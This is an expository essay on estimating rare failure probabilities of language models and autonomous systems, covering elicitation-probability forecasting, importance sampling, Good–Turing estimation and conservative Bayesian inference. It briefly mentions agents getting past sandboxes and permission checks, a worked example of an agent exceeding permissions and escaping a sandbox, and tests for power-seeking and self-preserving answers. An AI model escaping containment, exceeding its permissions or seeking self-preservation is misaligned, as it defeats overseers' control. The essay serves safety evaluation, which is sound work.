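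A test with no failures can contain more information than the rule of three uses. Because a language model's answers vary, a query it refused once may still have some chance of producing a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or from the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

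Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

−ln Q(n) = C/n^k

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest-scoring queries in a test. Suppose that Q is 1 in a million for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, Q will be about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failure and had no warning of this.

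Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's own models. They had a language model write queries asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

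In most of these tests, the target was one specific sentence containing the harmful information, because the researchers could calculate its probability with little compute. In practice, a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

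They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were reasonably accurate too, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act.

The method assumes that the pattern in the ten highest scores continues and that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues studied deployments up to about a thousand times larger than their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but didn't test that, and they didn't study what happens when users change what they ask. Someone trying to misuse a model will change their queries after a refusal, so a forecast based on a fixed source of queries may be too low for the people it is meant to cover.

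### Making rare outputs common

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Importance sampling needs fewer because it makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

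Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 50 is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If 500 answers were sampled from the original instead, there would be about a 95 percent chance that none were harmful. In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

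Testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. After it had answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which companies usually keep private for their most capable models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem for models whose internals are hidden. Angell and colleagues also rely on another model to judge which answers are harmful. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the samples will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low.

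Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to get round any safeguards, and for one version the chance was 19 percent. Angell and colleagues could still use a sample of 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the unseen ones. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups came from the same source and a random split leaves versions of the same question in each.

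### Estimating without a single bad example

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often language models will produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when inputs are drawn at random from a precisely defined source. The models always pick the most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the input. The probabilities range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the models have only one to four layers.

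One group of methods searches for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then uses importance sampling to correct for the search. Another works from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. But this assumes that the two parts vary independently.

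*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because the parts aren't independent. Wu and Hilton had also used the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice, to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

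Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability of the rare event using a series of thresholds. They keep the activations that pass the first threshold, generate variations on them, measure how many pass the next, and so on. If one in ten passes each of eight thresholds, the estimated probability is 1 in 100 million. Their method was often more accurate than the recombination method when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A team checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that errs towards overestimating.

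The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a network's structure, without finding any input that causes it. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1 percent of the time and they are treated as independent, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

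That calculation treats the features as independent. If all 20 were always active together, the true probability would be 1 percent, so most of the work is finding out which features tend to be active together. The proposal also needs a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophic action but that a useful system would almost never set off. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one, and its structural methods had not outperformed importance sampling when it published the proposal. A later post, *Competing with sampling*, sets the more modest general goal of using an explanation of the network's structure to match the accuracy of random sampling.

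### Kinds that nobody has listed

All of these methods need a rule for recognising the failure in question, such as a keyword, a judge or a detector. Good–Turing estimation asks instead how likely the next case is to be of a kind that hasn't appeared before. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar question while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimate is

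chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of cases)

Suppose a database contains 200 incidents, and 18 kinds of failure appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9 percent. This is because if we remove each incident in turn and check whether the other 199 include one of the same kind, 18 have no match. Each of those 18 would have been new if it had arrived last.

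Observed frequencies alone would give every unseen kind of failure a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the true combined probability of these kinds the "missing mass". The Good–Turing estimate of it has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases observed (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017), but chance variation can matter more. By a general bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the missing mass after 200 cases has less than a 5 percent chance of being more than about 12 percentage points above its average over repeated samples. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 30,000 cases. The bound covers every possible distribution, so the real variation is often smaller.

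The 9 percent chance is per incident. If a new system has five incidents, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is 38 percent. If the 200 incidents came from a log of 100,000 conversations, dividing the same 18 kinds by 100,000 gives a chance of only 0.018 percent that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure. Incident databases don't record the total number of conversations, so they can't be used to calculate this second figure.

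The estimate also depends on how the editors divide incidents into kinds. If they split 12 kinds that each appear twice into 24 that each appear once, the number of singletons rises from 18 to 42 and the estimate from 9 to 21 percent, although the incidents are the same. If every incident counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100 percent. The editors should therefore fix their rules for dividing incidents before they count, and use the same rules to decide whether the next incident is new.

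Duplicates have the opposite effect. If six of the 18 singletons enter the database twice by mistake, only 12 kinds appear once among 206 entries, and the estimate falls to 5.8 percent. The estimate would also be too low if editors tended to miss unfamiliar failures.

A change in the system is harder to correct for, because Good–Turing assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose all 200 incidents involved chatbots, and the next product is an agent that can make payments. The estimate is still 9 percent, because the formula doesn't take the ability to make payments into account. If 30 percent of the agent's incidents involve its new abilities and are all of new kinds, while the rest resemble the chatbots' incidents, the true figure is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.09, or about 36 percent. New users can have the same effect if they ask for things that earlier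 users didn't.

Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for AI incidents. The closest work in AI may be *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which uses the estimator to help explain why language models make up facts. Once researchers had settled the categories, they could apply the estimator to an existing incident database in an afternoon. They could test it by using one year's entries to estimate what share of the next year's would be of new kinds, then comparing the estimate with the actual share. A large gap would suggest that the systems, their users or the reporting had changed.

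The estimator may be more useful inside a company, where the number of tests is known. *Optimal discovery* uses it to choose which of several sources to ask for the next item. Suppose one team of testers has made 300 attempts and found three kinds of failure exactly once, while another has made 100 attempts and found six such kinds. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is about 1 percent for the first team and 6 percent for the second, so the company should put more effort into the second team's approach. A very low estimate for both teams would mean only that these methods had stopped finding new failures.

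### Combining earlier evidence with failure-free operation

Another way to allow for unlisted failures is to count outcomes instead of kinds of failure. A death on the road counts against a self-driving car whatever caused it, so an upper limit on the death rate estimated from test driving covers causes that nobody has thought of, provided they could have arisen during the test. But human drivers in the United States had only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A RAND Corporation study gives the same figure.

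A Bayesian analysis can reduce that distance by including evidence from before the road tests. But with no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which few people could justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious target rate ε, and a minimum below which no car's rate could fall. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

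After n miles without a death, the lowest possible confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst-case prior assumes that if the car meets its target, it barely meets it. It puts the rest of the probability just above p, where an unsafe car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

If a car is designed to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and an assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that it meets this target, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. This is because the evidence has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. A car that meets the target has a 99 percent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while one that is just worse than a human has a 47 percent chance, and the ratio of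 these chances is about 2.1.

An assessor who is only 10 percent sure beforehand needs 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. When *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads, far short of even 69 million. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that such a rate is possible.

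The record of past systems can inform the prior confidence θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking similar systems that passed similar checks for safety faults, starting from the share that proved free of such faults after long use, and lowering it somewhat in case the data are unreliable. This share is a base rate, so choosing a reference class poses the usual difficulties. The choice can matter a great deal, because raising θ from 10 to 90 percent in the formula reduces the required mileage by 407 million miles.

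For cars, a high θ could come from a simple safety system that stops the car, is separate from the machine learning, and can be checked by conventional engineering methods. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is the sandbox and permission checks around it. OpenAI's agents got past such barriers several times in 2026, so 90 percent confidence in them would need strong support. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. A major update or a move to another country can change the rate, and the 2020 paper treats the rates before and after such a change as two unknowns, with a prior for how they are related.

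### From frequency to severity

Even with these methods, a long list of mild surprises does not provide an estimate of serious ones, as Waymo's road tests illustrate. Waymo reported 528 disengagements, in which control passed to a human driver, over 51 months. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the record, checked the models' past forecasts and corrected their biases. Most of the corrected models then gave a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

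They nevertheless reject such forecasts as evidence of safety. The latest software update could have greatly increased the failure rate, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. Fewer disengagements also needn't mean fewer crashes, because human drivers may trust a better car more and take over more slowly when it makes a mistake.

Any forecast of severe failures from mild ones must assume how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse. Suppose that 10 percent of incidents cost more than $10,000 and 1 percent cost more than $100,000. If costs follow a power law, incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in cost, so 1 in 10,000 will cost more than $10 million and 1 in a million will cost more than $1 billion. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, can fit the same two percentages, but under it only about 1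 incident in 200,000 will cost more than $10 million and about 1 in 26 billion will cost more than $1 billion.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 20 at $10 million and by a factor of about 26,000 at $1 billion. Collecting more incidents that cost a few thousand dollars each would not help much in deciding which forecast is right.

Jones and colleagues found a similar effect in real data when they forecast how often a query's probability of eliciting a behaviour would exceed a threshold that almost none of the tested queries had reached. Their method, which uses only the ten highest scores, was out by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores was out by an average factor of between 2,000 and 11,000. The forecasts concerned the probability of one behaviour, not the damage it would do, but they show how badly ordinary cases can mislead about extreme ones.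 The researchers could tell which method was better because they had tens of thousands of further queries to check the forecasts against. Forecasts of catastrophes can't be checked this way because there will never be a comparable number of catastrophes.

Extending a curve from mild to grave failures also assumes that both have the same causes. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to stumble into, so a system that took one would probably have done so deliberately. If so, a model's rate of careless mistakes is almost no evidence of its rate of catastrophic actions, which could be zero or quite high. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since a careless agent with control of important equipment could do great harm by accident. But it is a reason not to fit a single curve to mild and grave failures.

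It may be better to break a grave failure into stages and measure each one. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its permissions in 1 run in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those attempts gets it out of its sandbox. If none of 60 escapes has caused serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent on the rate of serious harm per escape, or about 1 in 2 million runs. Waiting for 60 escapes would take about 6 million runs, and 6 million runs without serious harm would give the same bound directly. Measuring in stages therefore requires fewer runs only if researchers start 60 runs with the agent already outside a mock sandbox. They must then assume that the agent behaves as it would after a real escape, and that serious harm can result only from an escape.
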